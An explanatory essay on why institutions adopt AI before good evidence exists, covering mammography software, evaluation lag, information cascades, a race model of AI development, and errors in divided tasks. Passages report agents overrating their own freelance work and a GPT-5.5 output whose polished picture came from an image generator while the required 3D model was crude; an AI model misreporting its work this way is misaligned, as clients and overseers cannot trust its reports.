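Accuracy tests can be quick too. Suppose the military kept pictures of 1,000 labelled objects that no vendor had seen. It could run each new model on them in a day or so, and if the model found 60% of the objects, the margin of error would be about three percentage points:

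$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times 0.4}{1000}}\approx 0.03$$

Collecting and labelling the pictures takes much longer, but the military could reuse them for every new model. In May 2026 the Pentagon went from one approved AI vendor to eight on its most secret networks, and a shared test would show which of them did best at a given task. The 30-day rule leaves enough time for this kind of test if someone has already prepared it, but not enough to find out how analysts behave after months of relying on a model.

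### Paying for each mammogram

Payments can spread a technology and keep it in use long after researchers have found no benefit. Computer-aided detection, an earlier generation of mammography software, marks suspicious spots on a scan for a radiologist to check again. The FDA approved the first system in 1998, and in the early 2000s Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began paying extra for mammograms read with the software. Clinics that had it then earned more from each scan, whether or not it helped.

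The use of computer-aided detection among Medicare patients rose from 3.6% of mammograms in 2001 to 60.5% in 2006, according to *Short-Term Outcomes of Screening Mammography Using Computer-Aided Detection* (Fenton et al., 2013). By 2008 it had reached 74%.

Medicare did have some evidence. Freer and Ulissey (2001) had radiologists read 12,860 mammograms without the software and then look again at the areas it marked. The second look raised the number of cancers they found from 41 to 49. But radiologists who know that software will check a mammogram may read it less carefully the first time, so the study could not show how many cancers they would have found without the software.

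Two much larger studies compared mammograms read with and without computer-aided detection software in ordinary practice. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) covered 222,135 women at 43 clinics, seven of which introduced the software during the study. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) included 625,625 mammograms read by 271 radiologists between 2003 and 2009.

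| | Fenton, without | Fenton, with | Lehman, without | Lehman, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Share of cancers found | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Share of women without cancer who got the all-clear | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |

Fenton's study found a small rise in cancers detected, which could easily be chance, and a rise in false alarms, which probably was not. False alarms increased by about 30 for every 1,000 women without cancer, and biopsies rose by nearly 20%. Lehman's study, with newer equipment, found no increase in false alarms but no benefit either. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without the software, the share of cancers found was lower with it.

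Neither study assigned the software at random, so the clinics or patients that used it may have differed in other ways. The software may also be more useful as a substitute for a second reader. In a British trial, Gilbert and colleagues (2008) found that one reader with the software caught 198 of 227 cancers, while two readers without it caught 199. It could therefore save a reader's time in countries where two people read every scan. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each scan, and Medicare paid clinics to add the software to that single reading. The large studies found no gain from using it this way.

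In 2017, ten years after Fenton's first study, new billing codes ended the extra payment by setting one price for a mammogram with or without the software. Medicare covers some other unproven technologies only for patients who take part in a study. If it had done the same here, clinics could have started using the software just as early, and Medicare's payments would have helped produce the evidence.

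## Why does the evidence come late, and what do buyers use in its place?

Even when someone pays for a good test of an AI system, the result often arrives after the purchase and describes a model that its maker has already replaced. When no test has been run or published, buyers still have to decide, and they can usually see what other buyers have done. Copying them can lead a whole industry to the wrong choice, even if every buyer reasons sensibly.

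### Studies of last year's models

*When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 language-model evaluations published between 2023 and November 2026. The median age of the newest model in each evaluation was 474 days, or nearly 16 months. Among the 2026 publications whose model had an identifiable successor, 97% came out after that successor, up from 69% in 2023.

Slow peer review explains only part of the delay. In the 545 articles with usable journal dates, the typical model was already 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript, and publication took a median of 137 more days. More complicated evaluations did not take clearly longer than basic ones.

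Randomised trials in medicine are further behind. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) covers 11,628 papers, of which only 84 were randomised trials. The average age of the models in these papers grew from about four months in early 2023 to 18 months in spring 2026. The median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for preprints, which researchers post without waiting for peer review. Half of the 58 trials that named a model did not describe it precisely enough to identify the version.

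Bin Tareaf and colleagues blame the choice of model more than the length of trials. They found that 62% of the trials used a model family that its developer no longer updates, and that the 22 trials of families still being updated were no further behind than other studies. But a trial that starts with a current model and lasts two years may well end with a discontinued one, so long trials could produce the same pattern. They suggest designing trials so that researchers can switch to a newer model, which would help whichever explanation is right. Such a trial would test a way of working with AI, which may last longer than any particular model.

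Researchers also often test models that weren't the best available at the time. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured this gap on an index that combines many benchmarks. The typical paper's model was 10.45 points behind the best public model at the time of testing, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Most papers don't give their test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate them. In the 746 papers that did, the typical gap was only 3.5 points. Researchers who report carefully may also use better models, or the estimated dates may exaggerate the gap.

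About half of the abstracts in that study stated conclusions about "AI" in general, so a hospital manager who reads that AI fails at diagnosis may not realise that the researchers tested a cheap model from two years ago.

### Tests that don't exist or stay private

Some fields, including defence, have few public tests. CSIS's *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation* reports a search of a large preprint repository, which found that the number of papers on language model benchmarks grew from 54 to 8,208 between 2022 and 2025. Only about 2% concerned defence, and most of those were about cyberattacks and biosecurity.

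Two percent of 8,208 is about 160 papers, and the search could not count classified tests. It also covered language models rather than image recognition like Maven's. But military staff now use chatbots for planning and analysis, and a benchmark on cyberattacks doesn't show how well a chatbot does those tasks. CSIS recommends comparing how well people do the same task with and without AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* adds that the Defense Department has no standard, enforceable benchmarks for AI safety, and that experts don't agree on how often to retest a system already in use.

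AI companies are also disclosing less. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how open developers are about their models, fell from 58 to 40 over its past two releases, according to figures that Gringras and Salahshoor cite. The index covers much more than test results, so the drop doesn't show how many tests companies are withholding.

Buyers keep results to themselves too. Many US hospitals test their predictive models, but unless they publish the results, other hospitals can see only that they use the models.

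### What an old test is still worth

A test still has value after a new model comes out, but readers go wrong when they treat an old result as a measure of what AI can do today. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) points out that a 500-day-old study can still be right about what happened then, while a 20-day-old benchmark can mislead if it is published without details of how the researchers set up the model.

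Old results can make a good system look unproven. *Large language model processing capabilities of ChatGPT 4.0* tested several versions of ChatGPT on recommending treatments for cancer patients whose cases were hard enough to need a panel of specialists. On four cases, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o averaged 0.5 on the study's scale, and the August 2025 version averaged 0.88. Four cases are too few to measure the improvement precisely, but a hospital that relied on the older score could reject a useful tool.

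Both versions were called GPT-4o. A model can also get worse without a change of name. Zhang (2026), in *Same Name, Moving Target*, cites a fall in GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers from 84% to 51%, about chance level, between its March and June 2023 versions. A review that pools studies of "GPT-4" may therefore average results from several different systems.

*Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* found that newer models were better on average across several release periods, but models from the same period varied so much that release date did not reliably predict clinical performance. It recommends that hospitals stay on a fixed version and retest before they upgrade. A good result for the old model is a reason to expect a good result from the new one, but it doesn't replace testing the new one, which is the problem with the Pentagon's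 30-day deployment rule.

### Medicine had this problem before AI

In 1981 the sociologist John McKinlay described how new treatments and devices usually spread. According to McKinlay (1981), in *From “Promising Report” to “Standard Procedure”*, a typical innovation goes through seven stages:

1. A newspaper or medical journal publishes a promising report.
2. Doctors and hospitals adopt the innovation.
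3. The public comes to want it, and the government or insurers pay for it.
4. It becomes standard procedure, and researchers publish many studies without proper control groups.
5. Someone runs a randomised controlled trial.
6. If the trial finds no benefit, the profession attacks the trial.
7. Support slowly fades, usually once a replacement is available.

The randomised trial comes fifth, after the innovation has become standard, and by then it is much harder to run. Doctors who believe in a treatment think it unethical to withhold it from half their patients. McKinlay saw a double standard, since the same doctors thought it ethical to give everyone a treatment that nobody had properly tested. Hospitals that depend on an AI alarm have a similar problem, because they can't easily switch it off for half their patients to test its effect.

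Many weak studies can also obscure the findings of a few strong ones. McKinlay cites a review that found 152 studies of an operation meant to treat heart disease by tying off an artery in the chest. Only two of the studies were properly controlled, and both found the operation to be of no value.

McKinlay's scheme is too pessimistic as a general rule, though. One of his examples of an innovation that spread without proof was the CT scanner, which hospitals could now hardly do without. Keyhole surgery is now the usual way to remove the gallbladder. It also spread before the trials, which came after many surgeons had made up their minds, according to *The challenges faced in the design, conduct and analysis* of surgical trials. Waiting for a trial would have delayed both innovations.

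The health economist Martin Buxton described the timing problem in what others now call Buxton's law: "It is always too early, until suddenly, it is too late". *Scenario drafting to anticipate future developments in technology assessment* explains that a proper evaluation needs many patients, so a technology may have to spread before anyone knows whether it works, but waiting for the evaluation may keep a good technology from patients. England's health advisory body, NICE, now tries to avoid this problem by recommending some promising devices early while researchers collect the missing evidence. According to *NICE's early value assessment*, a commentary on this approach, the timing is still tricky because NICE has no evidence to assess if it starts too early, and there may be too many competing products to assess in the time available if it starts too late.

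Medicine offers some evidence of how often early adoption turns out to be a mistake. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed ten years of articles in a leading medical journal and found 363 that tested an established practice. Of these, 146 (40%) found the practice no better than a lesser alternative, which the researchers call a medical reversal. Another 138 (38%) confirmed that it was better, and the rest were inconclusive.

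A later search of three journals, *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019), found 396 reversals among 1,644 trials of practices already in use, or 24%. The share of all 3,017 trials is 13%, which looks much lower than the earlier figure, but the other 1,373 trials tested new practices, which can't be reversed because nobody has adopted them yet. In one reversal, people on a weight-loss programme lost 3.5 kg in two years with a wearable activity tracker and 5.9 kg without one.

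Researchers are more likely to test medical practices they doubt, so neither 24% nor 40% is the share of all practices that don't work. These figures are a reason to test AI tools that hospitals have adopted without testing, but they don't predict the results.

### How sensible buyers can copy a mistake

Buyers who can't see good tests can still look at what other buyers chose. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed how this can go wrong through an information cascade, in which each adopter copies earlier adopters and sets aside its own evidence.

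Suppose hospitals decide one after another whether to buy an AI system that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each hospital runs a small test that is right 70% of the time. Each can also see what earlier hospitals chose, but not their test results.

1. The first hospital has only its own test, so it does what the test suggests.
2. The second hospital can infer the first one's result from its choice. If its own test agrees, it makes the same choice. If its test disagrees, the evidence is evenly balanced and it tosses a coin.
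3. If the first two hospitals both bought the system, the third buys it whatever its own test found. Even after a bad result, it should think there is a 57% chance that the system is good, because the two purchases together outweigh one bad test.
4. The fourth hospital knows that the third would have bought the system anyway, so the third purchase tells it nothing. It is in the same position as the third and buys too, as does every hospital after it.

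If the system is actually bad, the first two decisions can go like this:

| First two hospitals | Chance | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Both reject it | 59.5% | All later hospitals reject it |
| Both buy it | 19.5% | All later hospitals buy it |
| One of each | 21% | The next two hospitals start again |

Splits don't last. After ten hospitals, the chance that no cascade has begun is only 0.04%. The chance that a long run settles on the wrong choice is therefore 19.5 divided by 79, or about 25%. For a private test that is right with probability $p$, it is

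$$\frac{(1-p)(2-p)}{2(1-p+p^2)}$$

Hospitals will likewise wrongly reject a good system in 25% of long runs, so cascades can also explain why adoption lags behind good evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that this happened with hybrid corn in Iowa between 1928 and 1941, when farmers knew about the new seed for an average of nine years before planting it.

Hospitals would do much better by sharing their results. If eleven of them pooled independent tests and went with the majority, they would be wrong only about 8% of the time:

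$$\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{11}{k}(0.7)^k(0.3)^{11-k}\approx 0.08$$

Even three pooled tests would be wrong only 22% of the time, less often than a cascade of a thousand hospitals. But pooling works this well only if the tests are independent, and eleven hospitals that all rely on the vendor's information sheet have only one test between them.

A well-informed first adopter can make the industry's choice less reliable. Suppose the first hospital's test is right 71% of the time, and everyone knows it. The second hospital trusts the first one's choice more than its own test, which is right 70% of the time, so it copies straight away, and so does every hospital after it. The whole industry then relies on a single test that is wrong 29% of the time.

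Unlike the buyers in the model, real buyers can phone each other and may need different things. A small rural hospital therefore has reason to put less weight on what a large teaching hospital bought. Watching others can also help, because it sometimes combines people's information efficiently, as Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) note in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review of later research.

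It is also hard to tell from adoption figures alone whether buyers are copying each other. The first Epic Sepsis Model spread quickly, but it came with software hospitals already had, so they might have installed it without considering what other hospitals were doing.

### Can one public test break a cascade?

In theory, cascades break easily. A hospital that sees 999 others using a system has no more evidence than one that sees two, and should be only about 75% confident that the system is good. If someone then published a bad test result, as accurate as the hospitals' own tests, a hospital whose own test was also bad would lower its estimate from 57% to 36% and reject the system. One whose test was good would still buy it. Hospitals would be acting on their own evidence again, and others could learn from their choices.

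A few public results can make a large difference over time. In an example where private tests are right 75% of the time, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that the thousandth buyer has an 81% chance of being in the correct cascade if nobody publishes results. The chance rises to 86% with an average of one public result per thousand buyers, and to 98% with an average of ten.

Adopters do sometimes change their minds that fast. In a New Mexico village, the share of growers planting a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much rose from nothing in 1945 to 60% in 1947. Two years later it was 3%, because the villagers had decided for themselves that the corn tasted worse.

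Published studies have often had less effect. By 1955, six controlled studies had found that the drug stilbestrol did not prevent miscarriages. According to figures McKinlay quotes, about 50,000 women a year were still getting it during pregnancy in the late 1960s. The use of computer-aided detection in US mammography also kept growing after a large 2007 study found no clear benefit.

The Epic Sepsis Model is a more recent case. After the critical Michigan study of 2021, some hospitals kept the original model. Many others switched to the rebuilt version, possibly because of the study, but did not wait for it to be tested across several health systems.

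A public test may not be enough, partly because people copy each other for other reasons too. Buyers may want the same system as their partners, fear punishment for being different, or like to conform. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that these pressures grow as more people adopt, but the evidence behind a cascade does not.

### Copying to look respectable

The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell offered another explanation in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983). They argued that organisations in the same field often become alike without becoming more efficient. Some of the pressure comes from laws and funders, and some from professionals with similar training. An organisation may also copy others that seem successful or legitimate when it doesn't understand a technology well or isn't sure of its own goals.

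A hospital board that buys an AI system for this reason wants patients, staff and funders to see the hospital as modern. It isn't treating other hospitals' purchases as evidence that the system works. McKinlay wrote in 1981 that some hospitals adopted innovations to improve their reputation and compete with other hospitals.

The two kinds of copying should lead to different behaviour when a tool does badly in a public test. A hospital that copied others because it thought they knew something has a reason to reconsider straight away, while one that copied them for respectability has little reason to change until the hospitals it admires do. If respectability matters more, a researcher may achieve more by persuading two famous hospitals to drop a bad tool than by publishing another study of it.

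The desire to appear legitimate can also lead institutions to test AI. If regulators and professional bodies expect good hospitals to validate their models, a hospital that wants to look respectable will do so, though perhaps only for show.

### Racing a rival

Some institutions know the evidence is missing but adopt AI anyway because they fear a rival will adopt it first. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a similar race between teams developing a very powerful AI. Their model isn't about buyers, but it shows how rivalry can make competitors less cautious.

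Each team has a skill level and chooses how careful to be, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The winner's level of care is the chance that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at $1-e$, where $e$ is its enmity towards the rival.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that one leads by $\Delta$ in skill. If the leader's care is $s$, the other team can overtake it only by cutting its own care to just below $s-\Delta$. It would then win, but with only about an $s-\Delta$ chance of avoiding disaster. Letting the leader win is worth $(1-e)s$ to it. Overtaking is therefore tempting whenever $s$ is greater than $\Delta/e$, so the most care the leader can take without provoking its rival is

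$$s=\frac{\Delta}{e}$$

or 1 if that is smaller. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's care is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.25, care rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. If the teams are level, neither can afford any care at all.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger can grow when teams know more about each other's abilities. In a cascade, by contrast, buyers who share information make fewer mistakes. Hospitals with a shared goal gain by publishing their tests, but two hostile militaries may not.

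Militaries fit the race model best of the four kinds of institution. Defense Secretary Hegseth's argument that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment" describes the problem the leader faces in the model. Trading firms partly fit it, since being first can be worth a lot of money. Courts don't have rivals in this sense, and a hospital loses little if a nearby hospital gets an AI scribe six months earlier.

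Even for a military, the model supports a narrower conclusion than it seems to, because it assumes that care always reduces the chance of winning. An army that finds out in testing that its software can't recognise tanks in snow is more likely to win a winter war. A race therefore gives the army no good reason to skip tests of whether the software works, though it does give it more reason to skip tests that mainly protect other people, such as tests of how often the software mistakes a farmer for a soldier.

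## How does dividing work into small tasks hide a model's weaknesses?

Institutions that do test AI often test it on one small part of a job. Task decomposition means dividing a job into smaller steps, some of which go to a model. A bank might divide a mortgage application so that one program reads the payslips, another works out the applicant's income, and others check identity, summarise the credit history and draft a letter for an employee to sign. Small steps are easier to test than a whole job, and a mistake in one seems minor. But a bank can have good test results for every step and still get many applications wrong.

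### Errors multiply

Suppose an application takes ten steps, the software gets each one right 95% of the time, and an error at any step spoils the result. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole application comes out right is

$$0.95^{10}\approx 60\%$$

Longer jobs need far more accurate steps:

| Accuracy of each step | 3 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 21% |
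| 99% | 97% | 90% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99% | 97% |

Real errors often share a cause, which can greatly change the success rate of the whole job. If one applicant in 20 sends a blurred scan that makes all ten steps fail, and no other application causes errors, each step scores 95% and so does the whole job. At the other extreme, if no two errors fall on the same application, half of all applications contain one. When ten steps each score 95%, the whole job's success rate can therefore be anywhere from 50% to 95%.

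A more realistic case is in between. Suppose a tenth of applicants are self-employed, and their unusual paperwork cuts the accuracy of each step to 59%, compared with 99% for everyone else. The average is still 95% per step, and about 81% of applications come out right, which is much better than 60%. But among the self-employed, only about one application in 200 comes out right. When errors share a cause, the overall result looks better, but the failures are concentrated on particular people.

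Multiplying the success rates of the steps can also underestimate how reliable the whole task is. Some errors do no harm, such as a misspelt street name in a summary, and a later step sometimes corrects an earlier error.

A dashboard that shows the accuracy of each step would look the same in these situations. For 1,000 applications, it would show that 9,500 of 10,000 steps were right, whether the 500 errors were in 50 applications or in 500.

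Scoring each step separately also misses mistakes that one step passes to the next. Suppose a bank processes a loan application in ten steps, and one program reads a yearly bonus as a monthly one. The next program correctly adds up the wrong figures, another correctly summarises the total, and the last writes a fluent letter approving far too large a loan. If the bank scores each step on how well it handled its own input, nine of the ten count as correct. To find the mistake, someone has to compare the letter with the payslips.

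### Single tasks and whole projects

Two benchmarks allow a rough comparison between AI's performance on single tasks and on complete projects. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study for OpenAI, tested models on tasks that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience had built from their own work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents whole projects that freelancers had done for pay. The design details below come from Epoch AI, a research group, and from Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

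| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI gets | One well-specified task | A client's brief and all the files for a project |
| Size | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | 240 projects from 23 kinds of freelance work |
| Typical product | A document, spreadsheet or presentation | A 3D model, video, floor plan or web app |
| Who judges it | An expert who doesn't know which version is the AI's | Three trained evaluators, by majority vote |
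| What counts as success here | At least as good as the expert's version | At least as good as the freelancer's version, so that a reasonable client would accept it |

The median freelance project took a person 11.5 hours and cost \$200.

When GDPval came out in 2025, the best models were approaching the quality of experts' work. In updated results, the top model matched or beat the experts about 74% of the time. On the Remote Labor Index, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects at the index's launch in October 2025, and the record was about 4% in early 2026.

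It has risen quickly since. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November, according to *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026). Better equipment may explain some of the rise up to Fable 5. The first agents had a budget of \$30 per project, while Fable 5 had \$150, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise its work.

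The difference between scores on the two benchmarks has narrowed from about 70 percentage points to between 33 and 59. It is 33 points if the best GDPval score is still 74%, and 59 if current models score 100%.

A buyer who compares models only on single tasks can end up with one that is worse at whole projects. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1* ranks models against each other on GDPval's tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866 points, but the third-placed model has 1,856, and on the usual scale a 10-point lead means winning only about 51% of comparisons. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Opus 5.5 ranks above Fable 5.2 on this test. On the Remote Labor Index, however, Fable 5.2 completes almost twice as many projects as Opus 5.5, which scores about 21%.

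Multiplying errors don't explain the whole difference, though. The Remote Labor Index includes a lot of 3D design, video and audio work, which GDPval's documents and spreadsheets don't test. And if errors simply multiplied, agents should do worse on longer projects, but the Center for AI Safety found that success rates were flat or slightly higher on projects that had taken people longer. Agents fail at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, yet finish some long coding jobs in minutes. Hours of human work are only a loose guide to the number of steps an AI needs, but the finding is still evidence that the kind of work matters more than its length.

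Some failures appear only when someone looks at the whole project. Among the failed projects that Scale Labs analysed, 14.8% had inconsistencies, such as a house whose design changed from one view to the next. Each view might pass a test by itself. In a newer project, GPT-5.5 had to produce a 3D model of a bathroom and a realistic picture made from it. The picture looked good, but it came from an image generator, and the 3D model was crude and misshapen.

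Even complete freelance projects are simpler than a job. The Remote Labor Index leaves out work that involves talking to the client. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in both benchmarks are so self-contained that high scores wouldn't mean AI could take over an entire profession.

Epoch AI's staff gave six models 11 realistic tasks from Epoch's own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In November Epoch ran another round that included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none of the six models in it met Epoch's standard for an employee, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*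 (Hong, 2026). A model can therefore meet about two thirds of a marking scheme and still not produce work that an employer would accept from its staff.

### Hand-offs lose information

In these benchmarks the AI gets all its instructions and files at the start, but in most institutions information has to pass between people and software, and some of it gets lost.

Bean, Payne and colleagues measured this loss in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised Oxford study of 1,298 adults in the UK. Participants imagined themselves in one of ten medical situations, such as being a student with a sudden, very severe headache. They chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three groups each used a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever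 they normally would at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the chatbots:

| | Chatbots alone | People using the chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

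The transcripts show that information was lost in two places, the first being between the person and the chatbot. Chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with incomplete information. The person added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16.

The second loss came between the chatbot's reply and the person's answer. When a chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, at least half of the people seem to have left it out of their answers. That is understandable, because the chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation and only 34% of the suggestions were right. Of the conditions people finally listed, 39% were right, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the good suggestions.

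Some failures came from the model's own answers rather than from the hand-off. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. A chatbot correctly told one to get emergency care, but the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

Ordinary tests would not have predicted these results. The chatbots nearly always did better on medical exam questions about the same topics than they did when people used them, and their exam scores were largely unrelated to how well those people did. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with patients simulated by another language model, the simulated patients got better results than the real people, and their scores again did little to predict which scenarios people would find hard.

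The participants were acting, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully. The chatbots also date from 2024. Newer ones may get fuller descriptions by asking better questions, but people would still have to recognise the right suggestion. Nurses and doctors should be better at both describing symptoms and recognising the right suggestion, so the 34.5% is not an estimate for hospital staff.

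The same kind of loss can happen between two programs. In Ontario's tests, 17 of 20 AI scribes left out key details. If a second program suggests diagnoses from the scribe's note, it has no access to a symptom the scribe omitted, even if it performs well on complete notes.

### Rules written for decisions

Lawmakers tend to regulate AI most strictly where it makes or shapes important decisions. A program that only prepares or supports a decision can fall outside the strict rules.

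The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties, including requirements on accuracy and human oversight, on a list of "high-risk" uses. The list includes software that helps judges research and apply the law and software that scores people's creditworthiness. Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. To qualify, the system must do one of these things:

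- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories
- improve something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a draft
- look for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- perform a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing or translating files.

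A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. For any other listed system, the company that makes it initially decides whether it is high-risk. The company has to document its reasons, and the authorities can challenge them.

These exemptions make sense for a single harmless program, such as software that finds duplicate files, which doesn't need a full risk assessment. But if a court buys ten such programs from ten suppliers, each supplier could honestly conclude that its own product doesn't materially influence any ruling, even though together the programs determine most of what the judge reads.

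The United States has a similar exemption in medicine. Under a 2016 law, some software that supports clinical decisions isn't a medical device, so it doesn't need FDA authorisation. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must give its recommendations to a health professional who can independently review the basis for them. In 2022 the FDA interpreted the exemption to exclude software that gives one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. In January 2026 it issued guidance saying it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

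The FDA accepts that independent review is unrealistic when a doctor has to act immediately, which counts against exempting software for emergencies. In less urgent cases, the exemption depends on whether a doctor could review the reasoning behind a recommendation. It doesn't require evidence that doctors actually review it, or that they notice when the recommendation is wrong.

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to military AI. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version covers weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, and semi-autonomous weapons that attack targets an operator has chosen. It requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Software that only recommends targets, such as Maven Smart System, is not a weapon, so the directive doesn't cover it.

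The laws of war and the Pentagon's general policies on AI and testing still apply to such software. But if two systems used the same model to recognise the same truck, only the one attached to a missile would have to meet the directive's requirements, even though the other could contribute to far more strikes.

### What a filter leaves out

A step that looks preparatory can still determine the outcome. Suppose a court receives 1,000 appeals, 100 of which deserve a hearing. A program passes 200 appeals to the judges, including 80 of those 100. If the judges decide all 200 correctly, an audit of their decisions would find no mistakes, but 20 people with good appeals would never get a hearing.

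The judges can't make up for this by being careful. The share of good appeals that succeed is

$$\text{share the filter passes}\times\text{share of those the judges recognise}$$

which can't be higher than 80% here, whatever the judges do.

The court would notice the filter's other mistakes, because the judges would be annoyed at having to read the 120 weak appeals it let through. If the supplier made the filter stricter, the judges would probably be happier with it, even if it now rejected 30 good appeals instead of 20. The people whose good appeals were rejected could report this more serious mistake, but the court no longer hears from them, just as lenders no longer hear from the safe borrowers they refuse.

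Filtering facts has the same effect. A commander can question everything in a file on a suspected fighter except what the software left out, such as a report that the man is a farmer. A doctor who sees a list of three treatments can review the reasons for all three without learning that a fourth would have suited the patient better.

On a careful reading, the EU exemption shouldn't cover the court's filter, because the filter materially influences who gets a hearing. But a supplier could easily describe it as sorting documents into categories.

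Finding out what a filter misses takes fairly little work. If the judges read 100 of the 800 rejected appeals, chosen at random, they would have about a 93% chance of seeing at least one good one. On average they would find two or three, which would let them roughly estimate the total.

### When dividing the work makes it more reliable

Dividing a job can also raise its reliability, because small steps are often easier to check. If the software makes an error at a step with probability $e$, and a checker catches and corrects a share $d$ of those errors before the next step, the chance that all $n$ steps come out right is

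$$\bigl(1-e(1-d)\bigr)^n$$

With ten steps and a 5% error rate:

| Errors caught at each step | Chance that the whole job is right |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| 50% | 78% |
| 90% | 95% |
| 99% | 99.5% |

Catching 90% of errors would cut the failure rate from 40% to 5%. The 90% is an assumption, and human reviewers may catch more or fewer.

The bank could instead check only the finished application. If that one check caught and fixed 90% of the bad applications, 96% of all applications would come out right, slightly more than with ten separate checks. More frequent checks therefore don't improve the result by themselves. Dividing the work helps if it is much easier to catch 90% of the errors in a single step than in a finished application, where nine later steps may hide a misread payslip.

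Mathematical proofs are unusually easy to check, because they can be formalised, which means written so that a computer program can check every step. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that these twin models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Hinchcliffe adds that about 1,000 agents shared the work. A single wrong step can ruin a proof, and a long proof has more steps to get wrong, but the agents could make many mistakes along the way because the proof checker rejects wrong steps. People still have to confirm that the agents proved the right theorem, but its statement is only a few lines long.

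Few institutions have a checker that good. They can use another language model instead, which helps. The Center for AI Safety found that agents overrated their own work on freelance projects and produced better results when a separate critic agent opened the files and sent the work back for revision.

But a model can share the weaknesses of the model it checks. The same researchers built an automated judge to replace their human evaluators and set its threshold using older models' work. It then greatly overrated the newer ones:

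| | Projects passed by people | Projects passed by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the AI models correctly, so it was useful for comparing them. It had trouble because judging a 3D model requires opening it in professional software and inspecting it, which the agents themselves do badly. A judge that looked only at GPT-5.5's bathroom picture would have missed the crude 3D model behind it.

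Checking helps much less when the checker shares the worker's weaknesses. Suppose the checker always misses half of the errors at each step because it has the same blind spots as the worker, and catches 90% of the rest. It then catches only 45% of all errors, and the chance of getting all ten steps right falls from 95% to about 76%.

The good cases differ from the bad ones mainly in what the checker can see and how well the checker can judge it. A person who compares an income figure with the original payslip can tell in seconds whether it is right, and can correct it before anything depends on it. If they get only the previous program's summary, they can check the arithmetic but can't tell that a payslip is missing. This becomes more likely as the work is divided between more programs, unless the original documents are passed along with the case.

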